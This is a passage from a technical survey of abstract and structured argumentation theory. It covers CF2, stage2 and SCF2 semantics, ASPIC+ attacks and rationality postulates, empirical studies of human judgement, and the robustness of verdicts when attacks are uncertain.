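The scheme also traces the disagreement between grounded and preferred semantics about g in the seven-argument example to the component {d, e}. In that example, d and e attack each other, both attack f, and f attacks g. The grounded base function accepts neither d nor e, which leaves both f and g provisionally defeated. The preferred base function picks d or e, and either choice defeats f and leaves g undefeated.

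Working forwards through the components is closely connected with *directionality*. Let U be a set of arguments that nothing outside U attacks. A semantics is directional if deleting everything outside U never changes which combinations of arguments in U it allows. Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, consider directionality crucial for modelling human judgement, because people who hear a new argument feel compelled to reconsider their earlier opinions only if it attacks one of the earlier arguments.

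The grounded, complete and preferred semantics are directional. The stable semantics fits the scheme but is not directional, because a single unattacked cycle of three arguments leaves the whole framework without an extension. Dvořák, König and colleagues explain in *Rediscovering Argumentation Principles Utilizing Collective Attacks* (2022) that the scheme yields directionality when the base function always returns at least one set.

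### CF2

The CF2 semantics, which Baroni and Giacomin first proposed in 2003, uses the largest conflict-free sets as its base function. In the ring of three these are {x}, {y} and {z}. Choosing z defeats w, so one extension is {z}. Choosing x or y leaves w with no accepted attacker. Since w forms a component by itself, CF2 then accepts it, and the other extensions are {x, w} and {y, w}.

In {y, w}, y defends w by attacking z. In {x, w}, nothing attacks z, so w is only provisionally defeated. CF2 still accepts w because its base function does not distinguish between undefeated and provisionally defeated arguments. Baroni and Giacomin also defined CF1, a semantics that makes this distinction and would leave w out in this case.

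CF2 chooses its conflict-free sets one component at a time, and this affects which arguments it accepts. The chain a → b → c has two maximal conflict-free sets, {a, c} and {b}, and a semantics that returned both would not sceptically accept a, although nothing attacks a. CF2 selects {a} first, deletes b and returns only {a, c}. More generally, Baroni and Giacomin prove that if a base function accepts a lone argument that does not attack itself, every extension the scheme produces contains the grounded extension. CF2 therefore never rejects an argument that the grounded semantics accepts, and the two agree on graphs without cycles.

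CF2 is bolder than the preferred semantics about w, which it accepts credulously, but more cautious about v. With v added, it returns five extensions ({x, v}, {x, w}, {y, v}, {y, w} and {z, v}), and no argument belongs to all of them, so the sceptical result is the same for three witnesses as for four. If instead x, y and z all attack w, and w attacks v but v does not attack w, the preferred semantics again accepts nothing, whereas CF2 accepts v in every extension, each time with a different witness. Baroni and Giacomin count this as a success. But v is a floating conclusion here, like g, so anyone who shares Horty's doubts about the yacht example is less likely to agree.

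A self-attacking argument is an odd cycle of length one. If an argument attacks itself and one other argument, no admissible set can contain that other argument, since nothing can defend it. Dung saw this as a problem for the preferred semantics. CF2 discards the self-attacking argument and accepts the one it attacks.

This approach gives up admissibility. In {x, w}, z attacks both members and neither attacks z, so somebody who held this position would have no answer to the most obvious objection. A proponent of w would also lose the discussion game for the preferred semantics. She can answer z with y, but the opponent then plays x, and she cannot reply with z, the only attacker of x, because z also attacks w. Baroni and Giacomin tried two semantics that keep admissibility. Both avoid the unwanted acceptance of v when v and w attack each other, but they still accept nothing when all three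 witnesses attack w. Admissibility makes this unavoidable, because no admissible set contains a member of an odd ring that has no outside attackers. Accepting any member of such a ring leaves some attack unanswered, so {x, w} is no worse in this respect than {y, w} or {z}.

### The ring of six

That justification does not apply to even rings. In a ring of six arguments, numbered 1 to 6, each argument attacks the next and 6 attacks 1. The preferred extensions are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. CF2 returns both of these and three pairs of opposite arguments, {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}.

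The set {1, 4} defends 3, because the only attacker of 3 is 2, and 1 attacks 2. But the set leaves 3 out, because 3 attacks 4. Nothing in the set attacks 3, so 4 is undefended. The same holds for 6, which attacks 1. A person who accepted 1 and 4 would be ignoring two objections without any justification in the graph, even though the ring has two extensions that leave no attack unanswered. Rings of four do not have this problem, since their largest conflict-free sets are exactly their preferred extensions.

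These extra sets can change whether an argument is rejected in every extension. If 1 and 4 both attack a seventh argument, every preferred extension rejects it because each contains either 1 or 4. CF2 also returns {2, 5} and {3, 6}, each with the seventh argument added, so some of its extensions accept that argument.

In *Stage Semantics and the SCC-recursive Schema for Argumentation Semantics*, Dvořák and Gaggl (2014) proposed the *stage2* semantics to overcome the problem. It keeps the recursive scheme but changes the base function. A set *covers* its own members and the arguments it attacks. The new base function allows a conflict-free set only if no other conflict-free set covers all the same arguments and more. In the ring of six, {1, 4} covers four arguments and {1, 3, 5} covers all six, so {1, 4} is excluded. In the ring of three, each argument covers itself and the next one, and none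 of these pairs contains another, so all three choices remain. For the example at the start of this section, stage2 gives the same extensions as CF2.

Cramer and van der Torre show that stage2 can still leave out an argument that has no accepted attacker, even when neither the argument nor any of its attackers lies on an odd ring. Suppose we add two self-attacking arguments, 7 and 8, to the ring of six, so that 1 attacks 7, 7 attacks 5, 4 attacks 8, and 8 attacks 2. All eight arguments now form one component. The set {1, 3, 5} covers everything except 8, and {2, 4, 6} covers everything except 7. Only a set containing both 1 and 4 covers both 7 and 8, so stage2 allows {1, 4} again. This leaves out 3, although its only attacker, 2, is not accepted.

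Cramer and van der Torre therefore proposed *SCF2*, which modifies CF2 by deleting all self-attacking arguments at the start and adding a condition to the base function. A set must contain an argument if it contains none of the argument's attackers and neither the argument nor any of its attackers lies on an odd ring. The base function then allows the largest conflict-free sets that meet this condition. In the ring of six, {1, 4} fails because it contains neither 2 nor 3. In the ring of three, every argument lies on an odd ring, so the condition doesn't apply and SCF2 gives the same result as CF2. In the example with 7 and 8, SCF2 deletes the two self-attackers and allows only {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}.

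The deletion serves a second principle, that an argument attacked by every extension should not affect the outcome, since no party to a debate would put it forward. CF2 violates this principle. Suppose p attacks q and r, q attacks r, and r attacks p and itself. CF2 returns {p} and {q}, both of which attack r. Without r, only the attack from p to q remains, and the only extension is {p}. So q is acceptable only because r is present, even though r itself can never be accepted. SCF2 returns only {p} whether or not r is present.

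SCF2 satisfies both principles, as well as directionality. According to Cramer and van der Torre, none of the nine common semantics they compared satisfies the two principles together. This test is less independent than it sounds, since they introduced the principles in the same paper and designed SCF2 to satisfy them. They left the computational complexity of SCF2 to later work.

### Infinitely many arguments

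The recursive procedure always stops on a finite framework, because each round works on fewer arguments than the last. Ringo Baumann and Christof Spanring found infinite frameworks on which it runs forever. In their example, accepting one argument defeats another, which splits a further argument off from an infinite component. Accepting that argument splits off the next, and so on. The definition of CF2 then never reaches the base function, so it does not determine whether the resulting set is an extension.

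Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)*, offer two repairs. One continues the procedure past infinitely many rounds, counting them with ordinal numbers. The other, called *cf1.5*, computes the components once and never splits them again. This is simpler, but it can contradict the grounded extension even in a small finite case. In the ring of four with the outside attacker u, cf1.5 deletes s and then takes the largest conflict-free subsets of what remains of the original component. It therefore returns {u, q} as well as {u, p, r}, although the grounded extension, {u, p, r}, rejects q.

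With infinitely many arguments, all these versions of CF2 and stage2 also lose directionality. Suppose there is an argument for every whole number from 1 upwards, and each attacks all the arguments with lower numbers. There are no cycles, so every argument is its own component. No two arguments can be accepted together. But if n is accepted, n + 1 has no accepted attacker and must be accepted too, which is impossible. Accepting nothing also fails, because 1 would then have no accepted attacker. The framework therefore has no extension. If we add p and q, which attack each other, and let p attack every numbered argument, the only extension is {p}, because accepting q would rule out p and again leave the numbered arguments without an extension. Directionality fails because no numbered argument attacks p or q, yet p and q on their own have two extensions, {p} and {q}.

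Each numbered argument has infinitely many attackers. When every argument has only finitely many, Andrews and San Mauro prove that cf1.5 always has an extension and is directional. The transfinite version of stage2 lacks both properties, and whether the transfinite version of CF2 has either is an open question. Infinite frameworks can arise when a system derives arguments by rule or keeps receiving new ones. A finished debate has finitely many arguments, so CF2 and stage2 are well defined for it.

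### Which semantics people follow

Several researchers have tested the semantics against people's judgements. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren presented formal arguments in plain English and found that people agreed with the theory in most cases. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues had earlier studied reinstatement and floating conclusions, but on graphs for which CF2 and the preferred semantics give the same result.

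Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume then ran two studies using graphs on which these semantics differ. Both included group discussion, which is known to encourage more rational thinking, so the answers reflect considered judgement more than first impressions. In the first, *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018), CF2 predicted people's judgements significantly better than the grounded and preferred semantics did (p < 0.001). Stage2 and SCF2 did equally well because they agree with CF2 on every graph in the study.

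The second study, *Empirical study on human evaluation of complex argumentation frameworks* (2019), used twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments each, for a total of 60 arguments. Cramer and Guillaume wrote each argument in ordinary language as part of a fictional scenario and also showed participants a drawing of the attacks. Participants therefore didn't have to infer the attacks from the text alone, and the results concern only the step from attacks to acceptance. According to *Comparing the cognitive plausibility of abstract argumentation semantics based on empirical studies*, both studies built on a preliminary one about which way people think attacks between ordinary-language arguments run.

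Of the 61 participants, Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 whose answers were often incoherent. Of the other 49, 22 followed a simple strategy of marking an argument as undecided whenever there was a reason for doubt, which matches the grounded semantics. In eleven of the twelve frameworks, most of the remaining 27 gave answers in line with CF2. In the twelfth, which contained a ring of six arguments, only 33% of them did, while 60% answered in line with the preferred semantics, stage2 and SCF2, which agree on that framework.

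Across the whole study, the grounded semantics, CF2 and SCF2 all predicted participants' judgements better than the preferred semantics and stage2 (p < 0.001). SCF2 predicted them better than the grounded semantics and CF2, but the difference was not significant. Stage2 and SCF2 differed on only one five-argument framework, where most participants' judgements of all five arguments matched SCF2's predictions.

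The firmest result is that the preferred semantics did badly in both studies. The grounded semantics was among the worst predictors in the first study and among the best in the second. More complicated graphs may lead people to use the simpler strategy, but neither study was designed to test that. The agreement in eleven of the twelve frameworks does not show that CF2 predicts people's answers better than the grounded semantics in general, because it comes from a group selected because their answers did not match the grounded semantics.

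The evidence for SCF2 over CF2 is even weaker. It comes from a single framework containing a cycle of six arguments, and Cramer helped design SCF2 after seeing the results of that study. Cramer and van der Torre call the findings preliminary and present the superiority of SCF2 as a hypothesis for future experiments.

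## What counts as an attack, and which way it points

The disputes over floating conclusions and reinstatement depended largely on how someone had drawn the graph of attacks. In *structured argumentation*, every argument has premises, inferences and a conclusion, and fixed definitions use these parts to determine which arguments attack which others. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes a widely used version called ASPIC+.

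### Three places to attack an argument

An ASPIC+ argument starts from premises and applies rules of inference to them. Some premises are axioms, which nobody may attack, and the rest are *ordinary premises*, which may turn out to be false. A *strict* rule guarantees its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. A *defeasible* rule creates only a presumption, for example that what a witness reports is true. A *subargument* is any part of an argument that is itself an argument.

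Suppose somebody argues that John was in London this morning because he was in Holland Park. Jan then reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time. This *undermines* the argument, because it contradicts a premise. The first speaker answers that she saw John in the park. She now infers his presence from what she saw, so Jan's report *rebuts* a conclusion. Somebody else then points out that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and that Jan is his friend. This *undercuts* the inference from Jan's report to its truth, because Jan has a reason to lie, but it is not evidence about where John was.

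| Kind of attack | A attacks B if A concludes | Can a preference block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | the opposite of an ordinary premise of B | yes |
| Rebutting | the opposite of something B infers by a defeasible rule | yes |
| Undercutting | that a defeasible rule does not apply where B uses it | no |

Nobody can rebut the conclusion of a strict rule. Anyone who rejects such a conclusion must also reject at least one of the claims it was drawn from, so the attack should target an earlier step in the argument. An attack on a subargument counts as an attack on every argument that contains it.

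A ranking of the arguments determines which undermining and rebutting attacks succeed. If A attacks B in either way at the subargument B′, the attack succeeds unless B′ ranks strictly above A. The sighting in the park and Jan's report contradict each other, so each attacks the other. If the sighting ranks higher, only its attack on the report succeeds, and the graph gets one arrow. If neither ranks higher, both attacks succeed, and the graph gets two. Undercutting attacks succeed whatever the ranking. Modgil and Prakken call successful attacks *defeats*, and the semantics uses them as its relation R.

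### When accepted conclusions contradict each other

Deriving attacks from content doesn't by itself guarantee sensible results. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found a fault in the original ASPIC system and in several others. In their main example, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Two strict rules add that a married man has a wife and that a bachelor has none. This gives six arguments:

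1. John wears a ring.
2. John stays out late.
3. John is married (from 1).
4. John is a bachelor (from 2).
5. John has a wife (from 3).
6. John has no wife (from 4).

In the original system, arguments 5 and 6 attack each other and there are no other attacks. The grounded extension is therefore {1, 2, 3, 4}, whose conclusions include both that John is married and that he is a bachelor.

The semantics has done its job correctly here. Caminada and Amgoud trace the fault to missing conflicts, since the system has no means of reasoning from "John has a wife" back to "John is not a bachelor". They propose three *rationality postulates* that the conclusions of every extension should satisfy:

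- *Direct consistency*: they never include both a statement and its negation.
- *Closure*: they include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- *Indirect consistency*: adding everything that follows by strict rules never produces a contradiction.

The result about John meets only the first requirement. "Bachelor" is not literally the negation of "married", but together with the strict rules, the two imply that John both has and does not have a wife.

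The repair has two parts. The first adds the *transposition* of each strict rule, so a theory with "if p, then q" also has "if not q, then not p". This creates argument 7, that John is not a bachelor (from 5), and argument 8, that he is not married (from 6). Argument 7 attacks 4 and argument 8 attacks 3, which reduces the grounded extension to {1, 2}. But 4 also attacks 7, and 3 attacks 8, so one preferred extension still contains both 3 and 4. The second part therefore forbids attacks on the conclusions of strict rules, as ASPIC+ now does. The preferred extensions are then {1, 2, 3, 5, 7}, in which John is married, and {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}, in which he is a bachelor.

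The evidence about John stayed the same, and only the attack relation changed. A semantics can be applied to any attack relation, but it gives consistent conclusions only for some. Modgil and Prakken state that, in ASPIC+, every complete extension satisfies the three postulates if the strict rules include their transpositions, the axioms are consistent, and the ranking of arguments meets some modest requirements. Under these conditions, every such extension also satisfies a fourth postulate, that an extension containing an argument also contains its subarguments.

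A debate comes with no list of strict rules, and some conflicts are easy to miss without one. Caminada and Amgoud give abstract examples of conclusions that are consistent in pairs but not all together. For instance, a candidate might promise lower tax revenue, higher spending and a smaller deficit. Any two of these promises are compatible, so comparing the statements in pairs, as relation classifiers do, will reveal no attack. Every semantics described so far will then accept all three. In ASPIC+, a strict rule would combine two of the promises into an argument against the third.

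### Contradiction has no direction

Contradiction between two statements is always mutual, but attack need not be. Someone who has found only contradictions must therefore record attacks in both directions between each contradictory pair, or find another reason to leave one out.

Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis (2005), in *Symmetric Argumentation Frameworks*, studied frameworks in which every attack is mutual. They assume finitely many arguments, at least one attack and no argument that attacks itself. Every argument then defends itself, because it attacks whatever attacks it, so every conflict-free set is admissible.

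The first is that *every argument is credulously accepted*. If an argument x does not attack itself, the set {x} is conflict-free and admissible, so some preferred extension contains x.

The second is that *the grounded extension contains exactly the unattacked arguments*. Building it starts with those arguments. Since all attacks are mutual, an unattacked argument attacks nothing, so it cannot defend any other argument, and the construction stops after one round.

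Third, sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics gives the same list. If y attacks x, some preferred extension contains y and therefore leaves out x.

CF2 adds nothing when all attacks are mutual. Arguments connected by mutual attacks all lie in one strongly connected component, and no argument outside it attacks it, so CF2 returns the maximal conflict-free sets, which are also the preferred extensions.

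The semantics therefore adds little when a detector finds only contradictions. An argument is accepted if nobody contradicted it and undecided if somebody did, which is already clear from the list of contradictions. A judge can't tell from the extensions which side of a debate is ahead, but they do show which arguments somebody could hold together, which is why Coste-Marquis and colleagues go on to study acceptance for sets of arguments.

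Coste-Marquis and colleagues consider symmetry a fairly mild assumption, since arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other. *Logical limits of abstract argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Besnard, 2013) argues that symmetric relations are generally unsuitable, because they fail whenever three or more statements conflict only jointly. The candidate's promises of lower revenue, higher spending and a smaller deficit conflict in this way. Suppose that each promise attacks the argument combining the other two, and that this argument attacks it back. The three promises taken singly are still conflict-free, so with mutual attacks they form an admissible set, and some preferred extension contains all three. Under symmetry, the semantics therefore can't guarantee consistency, and it also can't decide between conflicting arguments.

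Some attacks are not contradictions. Caminada and Amgoud illustrate this with an object that somebody takes to be red because John says it looks red. If Suzy says it looks blue, her report contradicts the conclusion. If somebody points out that a red light is shining on the object, this removes the reason for believing that the object is red. It doesn't contradict the conclusion, because a red object can also be under a red light.

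The last reply in the homework quarrel, "Today is no holiday", is similar. It is compatible with "there is no school tomorrow", but it attacks the step from a free day tomorrow to putting off the homework today. Suppose the demand to do the homework now (a) and the child's answer that it can wait (b) attack each other, and the parent's reply (c) undercuts b. Nothing attacks c, so the grounded extension is {a, c}, as it was in the original chain. A contradiction detector would find the conflict between a and b but miss the attack from c, which would leave c unconnected to the quarrel and both a and b undecided.

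### Where the direction comes from

The simplest source of direction is the order of speaking: each reply attacks the statement it answers. This assumes that a reply overrides what came before, so a speaker could win by repeating a denial last. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, show how much the assumption can matter with an exchange that Rahwan and colleagues used in their experiments on reinstatement:

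- The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- The battery was changed today, so it is working.
- The garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed.

As a chain of one-way attacks, this example has the same form as the homework quarrel, and the first argument is accepted. Prakken and de Winter instead treat every premise as uncertain and every inference as defeasible, and they give each premise its own node. The premise that the battery is not working then attacks the second argument in return, and the premise that the battery was changed today attacks the third. Only two of the resulting graph's three preferred extensions contain the first argument, so it is no longer sceptically accepted. The grounded semantics leaves it undecided.

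A graph with one node for each turn can't show these counterattacks. The first argument's conclusion, that the car will halt, contradicts nothing in the reply. Its premise does, but the premise has no node of its own. In Rahwan and colleagues' experiments, people were less confident of the first conclusion after the whole exchange than after the first argument alone. Prakken and de Winter point out that nobody knows which of the two graphs the participants had in mind.

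A preference between arguments can also determine the direction of a conflict, but someone has to supply the preference ranking. ASPIC+ accepts rankings from any source. Modgil and Prakken mention the reliability of witnesses, the statistical strength of a generalisation, the date of a rule and legal precedence. Such rankings order individual premises and rules, so a further principle is needed to rank whole arguments. The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rules used in the arguments. The *weakest-link* principle compares their weakest premises and rules.

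The last-link and weakest-link principles can give the same attack opposite directions. In Modgil and Prakken's example, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and people who misbehave may be denied access, but professors may not. Suppose the rule about misbehaviour and access is the strongest, the rule about professors is next, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest. Suppose also that it is less certain that the person snored than that the person is a professor. The argument for denying access then wins under the last-link principle but loses under the weakest-link principle.

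According to Modgil and Prakken, some researchers prefer the last-link result here, because the conflict is between two rules about access and doubt about the snoring is irrelevant to it. But they also give a factual example with the same form. Somebody born in Scotland is presumably Scottish and so presumably likes whisky, whereas somebody who loves fitness presumably does not. Here doubt about the first step should weaken the whole argument, which favours the weakest-link principle. So even a reader who knows how all the premises and rules rank must decide whether the speakers are arguing about norms or about facts.

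The graph can represent credibility in two ways. Credibility can serve as a preference, so that a reliable witness's report attacks an unreliable one's and not the reverse. This assumes that somebody can compare the sources, and the unreliable report is still accepted if nobody contradicts it. A lack of credibility can also be a separate argument that undercuts the witness's report, even when no other witness disagrees. Modgil and Prakken treat Jan's friendship with John in this second way, and Prakken did much the same with the two witnesses who disagreed about a stabbing. Some automated systems use the credibility of sources to decide the direction of attacks between conflicting texts, and their designers have to choose between these treatments.

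Undercutting needs no ranking and doesn't depend on who spoke last, because the content of the arguments determines the direction of attack. The red light is a reason to distrust the inference from looking red to being red, but the object's colour is no reason to doubt that the light is on. To recognise an undercutting attack, however, a reader must identify the inference it targets. Bhattacharjee and Anand (2025), in *AKReF*, note that existing annotated datasets do not mark inference rules, so nobody can detect undercutting attacks in them. They propose finding inferences through words such as "because" and "therefore", and then building a graph that labels every attack as undermining, rebutting or undercutting. They illustrate the method on an essay, which doesn't show how accurately a person or a model could apply it to other texts. The child in the homework quarrel uses no word like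 "because" or "therefore", and never states the conclusion that the homework can wait.

### When one attack implies another

Esther Anna Corsi and Christian Fermüller use the term *attack principles* for rules about when one attack follows from another. Corsi's *Argumentation Theory and Alternative Semantics for Non-Classical Logics* (2021) develops these principles for graphs that record each argument's claim but not its reasons. The central principle is that if X attacks a claim F, and another claim F′ entails F, then X also attacks F′. For example, "the sun is shining" attacks "it is rainy", so it also attacks "it is rainy and cold". By the same principle, anything that attacks "A or B" attacks A and attacks B, since each entails "A or B".

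Corsi calls these principles *weak* because they require little and are easy to justify. The *strong* principles reverse these implications and are much harder to defend. One is that whatever attacks "A and B" must attack A or attack B. The candidate's promises are a counterexample, since "the deficit will shrink" attacks "tax revenue will fall and spending will rise" without attacking either part. Another is that an argument that does not attack a claim must attack its negation. A remark about the weather would then have to attack either "today is Tuesday" or "today is not Tuesday".

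Corsi aims to recover logics from attacks, using the principles in place of the usual truth values. Recovering classical logic requires some of the implausible strong principles. To separate the reasonable principles from the others, she reads "X attacks A" as meaning that, from some point of view, A is false whenever X is true. The principles that hold under this reading give a weaker logic, which lacks three of the rules in a standard proof system for classical logic.

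One could use the weak principles to check a list of inferred attacks. If the list includes an attack on "it is rainy" but none from the same argument on "it is rainy and cold", either the first attack is wrong or the second is missing. This works for attacks on claims, but not for undercutting attacks. The red light undercuts the argument that an object is red because it looks red. It does not attack the argument that the object is red and round because the manufacturer's label says so, although "red and round" entails "red". Adding missing attacks in this way is therefore unsafe if the list does not distinguish undercutting from rebutting.

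### Drawing the graph straight from the text

Prakken and de Winter mainly warn against translating examples in ordinary language directly into abstract graphs without any theory of what the arguments contain. They take one case from Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, in which three friends discuss a hike. Tom says they have time today, so they should go. Ben says clouds are a sign of rain, so they should cancel. Tom answers that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but will not grow, so it will stay dry.

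Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex drew a chain in which each remark attacks the one before. Dan's argument is then accepted, Tom's second is rejected, Ben's is accepted, and Tom's first, the proposal to hike, is rejected, even though Dan, who spoke last, thinks they can go. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex concluded that attacks alone cannot represent how arguments support one another, so they added a second kind of arrow for support. Their new graph also contains an attack from Dan's argument on Ben's. Even without the support arrows, that attack leaves Ben's argument rejected and the proposal to hike accepted.

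Prakken and de Winter's ASPIC+ version leaves the friends' disagreement about the weather unresolved, so there are several preferred extensions. The hike is credulously but not sceptically accepted, whereas earlier analyses of the same four remarks led either to rejection or to acceptance.

Prakken and de Winter also discuss an example from Anthony Hunter's work on probability in argumentation. One argument says that a patient's symptoms point to a cold, and another says that influenza is also possible because it is common at the moment. Hunter draws a one-way attack from the second argument to the first, although he gives the second a probability of only 0.1 and the first 0.9. "But why is the attack asymmetric?" Prakken and de Winter ask. If the second argument undercuts the first, the attack is one-way, but the premises of both arguments are then certainly true, so Hunter's probabilities,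 which measure doubt about premises, do not fit. If the arguments offer rival diagnoses, they attack each other. Prakken and de Winter find no principled reading that supports both the one-way attack and the probabilities.

They add that in real applications the original arguments are always available, so anyone who works only with the graph is choosing to ignore information. This is a good reason to keep the text and record what kind of attack each arrow stands for. But structured argumentation still requires interpretation. Prakken and de Winter's version of the hike uses nine defeasible rules and three pairs of incompatible weather conditions to represent four short remarks. The friends state few of these outright, so another analyst could choose different ones. Still, a critic can dispute a stated rule, such as "clouds are a sign of rain", more easily than an unexplained arrow.

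*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) places uncertainty in the premises and rules used to build arguments. If several arguments rely on one uncertain premise, removing it removes all of them and every attack they make. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that uncertain premises and rules can produce collections of possible graphs that cannot be represented by any framework in which each uncertain argument is present or absent independently of the others.

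## Which verdicts hold however the uncertain attacks turn out

In the chain a → b → c, the grounded extension is {a, c}, but a reader who misjudges the relation between just two arguments can get a different result. If the reader sees a false attack from c to a, the chain becomes a ring and the grounded extension is empty. If the reader reverses the first attack, so that b attacks a, the extension is {b}. If the reader leaves out the first attack, as a strict reader of the homework quarrel would, the extension is {a, b}.

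Not every mistake matters. With nine ordered pairs, there are nine ways to be wrong about whether one attack exists.

| Mistake about the chain | Grounded extension |
|---|---|
| omitting b → c, or adding b → b or c → b | {a, c}, as before |
| omitting a → b | {a, b} |
| adding a → c or c → c | {a} |
| adding a → a, b → a or c → a | empty |

Getting an attack backwards combines two of these mistakes, since it omits one attack and adds another. All three harmless mistakes involve b, the rejected argument, but so do two of the harmful ones.

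### Mistakes that leave the verdict alone

In *Dynamics in Argumentation with Single Extensions*, Boella, Kaci and van der Torre worked out when deleting an attack leaves the grounded extension unchanged. This depends on the statuses of the attacker x and its target y. The last column of the table shows when adding an attack leaves the extension unchanged.

| x | y | Deleting x → y | Adding x → y |
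|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | no such attack exists | changes the extension |
| accepted | undecided | no such attack exists | can change it |
| accepted | rejected | can change it | no effect |
| undecided | accepted | no such attack exists | changes the extension |
| undecided | undecided | can change it | no effect |
| undecided | rejected | no effect | no effect |
| rejected | accepted | no effect | can change it |
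| rejected | undecided | no effect | no effect |
| rejected | rejected | no effect | no effect |

The last column follows from how the grounded extension is built. Suppose y is not accepted. A new attack from x on y gives no accepted argument a new attacker, so all the accepted arguments stay in the extension. Further arguments could enter only if the new attack defended something against y, which requires x to be accepted and y not to have been rejected already.

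A new attack from a rejected argument on an accepted one is the easiest case to misjudge. If b → a is added to the chain, a still attacks b, but nothing else defends a, so the grounded semantics no longer accepts it. If another unattacked argument also attacked b, a would still be accepted.

Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics*, compare seven semantics using two kinds of principle about such changes. *Persistence* principles concern whether an existing extension survives, and *monotonicity* principles concern whether new ones appear. The added attack b → a shows the difference. The set {a, c} is still a complete extension, so it persists, but the empty set and {b} are now complete extensions too. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, so it is now empty, even though {a, c} is as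 defensible as before.

The rule about rejected targets also holds in graphs that record support as well as attack. *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies seven versions of the complete semantics for such graphs. In all seven, adding an attack on a rejected argument left every argument's status unchanged, but deleting an attack between two undecided arguments could change the statuses.

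An argument b that two accepted arguments attack can stop being rejected when one of the attacks turns out to be a mistake. In an example from Boella and colleagues, a attacks b, while b and c attack each other. The grounded extension is {a, c}, so b has two accepted attackers. Without the attack from a, the extension shrinks to {a}, since c was accepted only because a attacked b, so b is no longer rejected. The second attacker keeps b rejected if no path of attacks with an odd number of steps leads from b to it, because its acceptance then cannot depend on b's rejection.

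Floating conclusions are fragile in a similar way. In the seven-argument example, d and e attack each other, both attack f, and f attacks g. If the attack from d to f is a mistake, removing it leaves f and g undecided under the grounded semantics, because f still has an undecided attacker. But the preferred extensions change from {a, c, d, g} and {a, c, e, g} to {a, c, d, f} and {a, c, e, g}, so g is no longer sceptically accepted. Boella and colleagues use the same graph to distinguish the two semantics. Sceptical acceptance of g requires both attacks on f to be right, which is a reason for caution about g that doesn't depend on intuitions about the yacht or skates examples.

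Amgoud and Vesic (2020), in *Dung's semantics satisfy attack removal monotonicity*, prove that deleting an attack on an argument never worsens that argument's status under the grounded, complete, preferred or stable semantics. A falsely recorded attack can therefore harm its target but never help it. Deleting an attack can help or harm other arguments. For example, deleting a → b from the chain helps b, which causes c to be rejected.

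### Settling every doubt at once

These principles deal with one change to a known graph. A reader who doubts several attacks has no single graph to start from. Whether one doubtful attack matters depends on the statuses of the claims, and those statuses may depend on whether another doubtful attack holds.

*A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) defines an *incomplete argumentation framework* by four sets: certain arguments, uncertain arguments, certain attacks and uncertain attacks. A *completion* is an ordinary framework that contains every certain item and either includes or omits each uncertain one. If an uncertain argument is omitted, so are all attacks to and from it. If only attacks are uncertain, k uncertain attacks give 2ᵏ completions.

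An argument is *possibly accepted* if it is accepted in at least one completion, and *necessarily accepted* if it is accepted in all of them. When a semantics allows several extensions, acceptance can mean belonging to at least one extension (credulous) or to all of them (skeptical). An argument is therefore necessarily credulously accepted if every completion has some extension that contains it.

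Consider six arguments. It is certain that b attacks c and that d attacks e. It is uncertain whether a attacks b, whether c attacks a and whether e attacks f. This gives eight completions, but d, e and f have no connection to the other three, so the two groups can be treated separately. The group a, b and c has four completions, with these statuses under the grounded semantics:

| Uncertain attacks present | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
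|---|---|---|---|
| neither | a, b | c | none |
| a → b only | a, c | b | none |
| c → a only | a, b | c | none |
| both | none | none | a, b, c |

All three arguments are possibly accepted, but none is necessarily accepted. In the other group, d has no attacker and is accepted in every completion, so e is always rejected. This means that f is accepted whether or not e attacks it. Both d and f are therefore necessarily accepted, and f is an example of an argument that has this status even though an attack on it is uncertain.

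The table contains more information than the two labels do. The argument a is accepted in three of the completions and rejected in none, so a judge could report that a is never rejected. This is weaker than necessary acceptance, but it still distinguishes a from b and c, which are each rejected in at least one completion.

The verdicts also depend on the semantics. The preferred semantics gives the same four results as the grounded semantics, since the only preferred extension of a ring of three is empty. CF2 has an extension for each member of the ring, so a belongs to some CF2 extension in all four completions and is necessarily credulously accepted. b and c are not, because each belongs to no CF2 extension in at least one completion without a ring.

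### What it costs to consider every completion

Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues (2021) studied how hard it is to decide possible and necessary acceptance, and Mailly tabulates their results. The results appear below beside those for known attacks.

| Question about x | Attacks known | True in some completion? | True in every completion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the grounded extension? | polynomial time | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
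| In some preferred extension? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| In every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| In some stable extension? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| In every stable extension? | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ exactly when its negation belongs to Π₂ᵖ. Σ₃ᵖ is one level higher and contains both classes.

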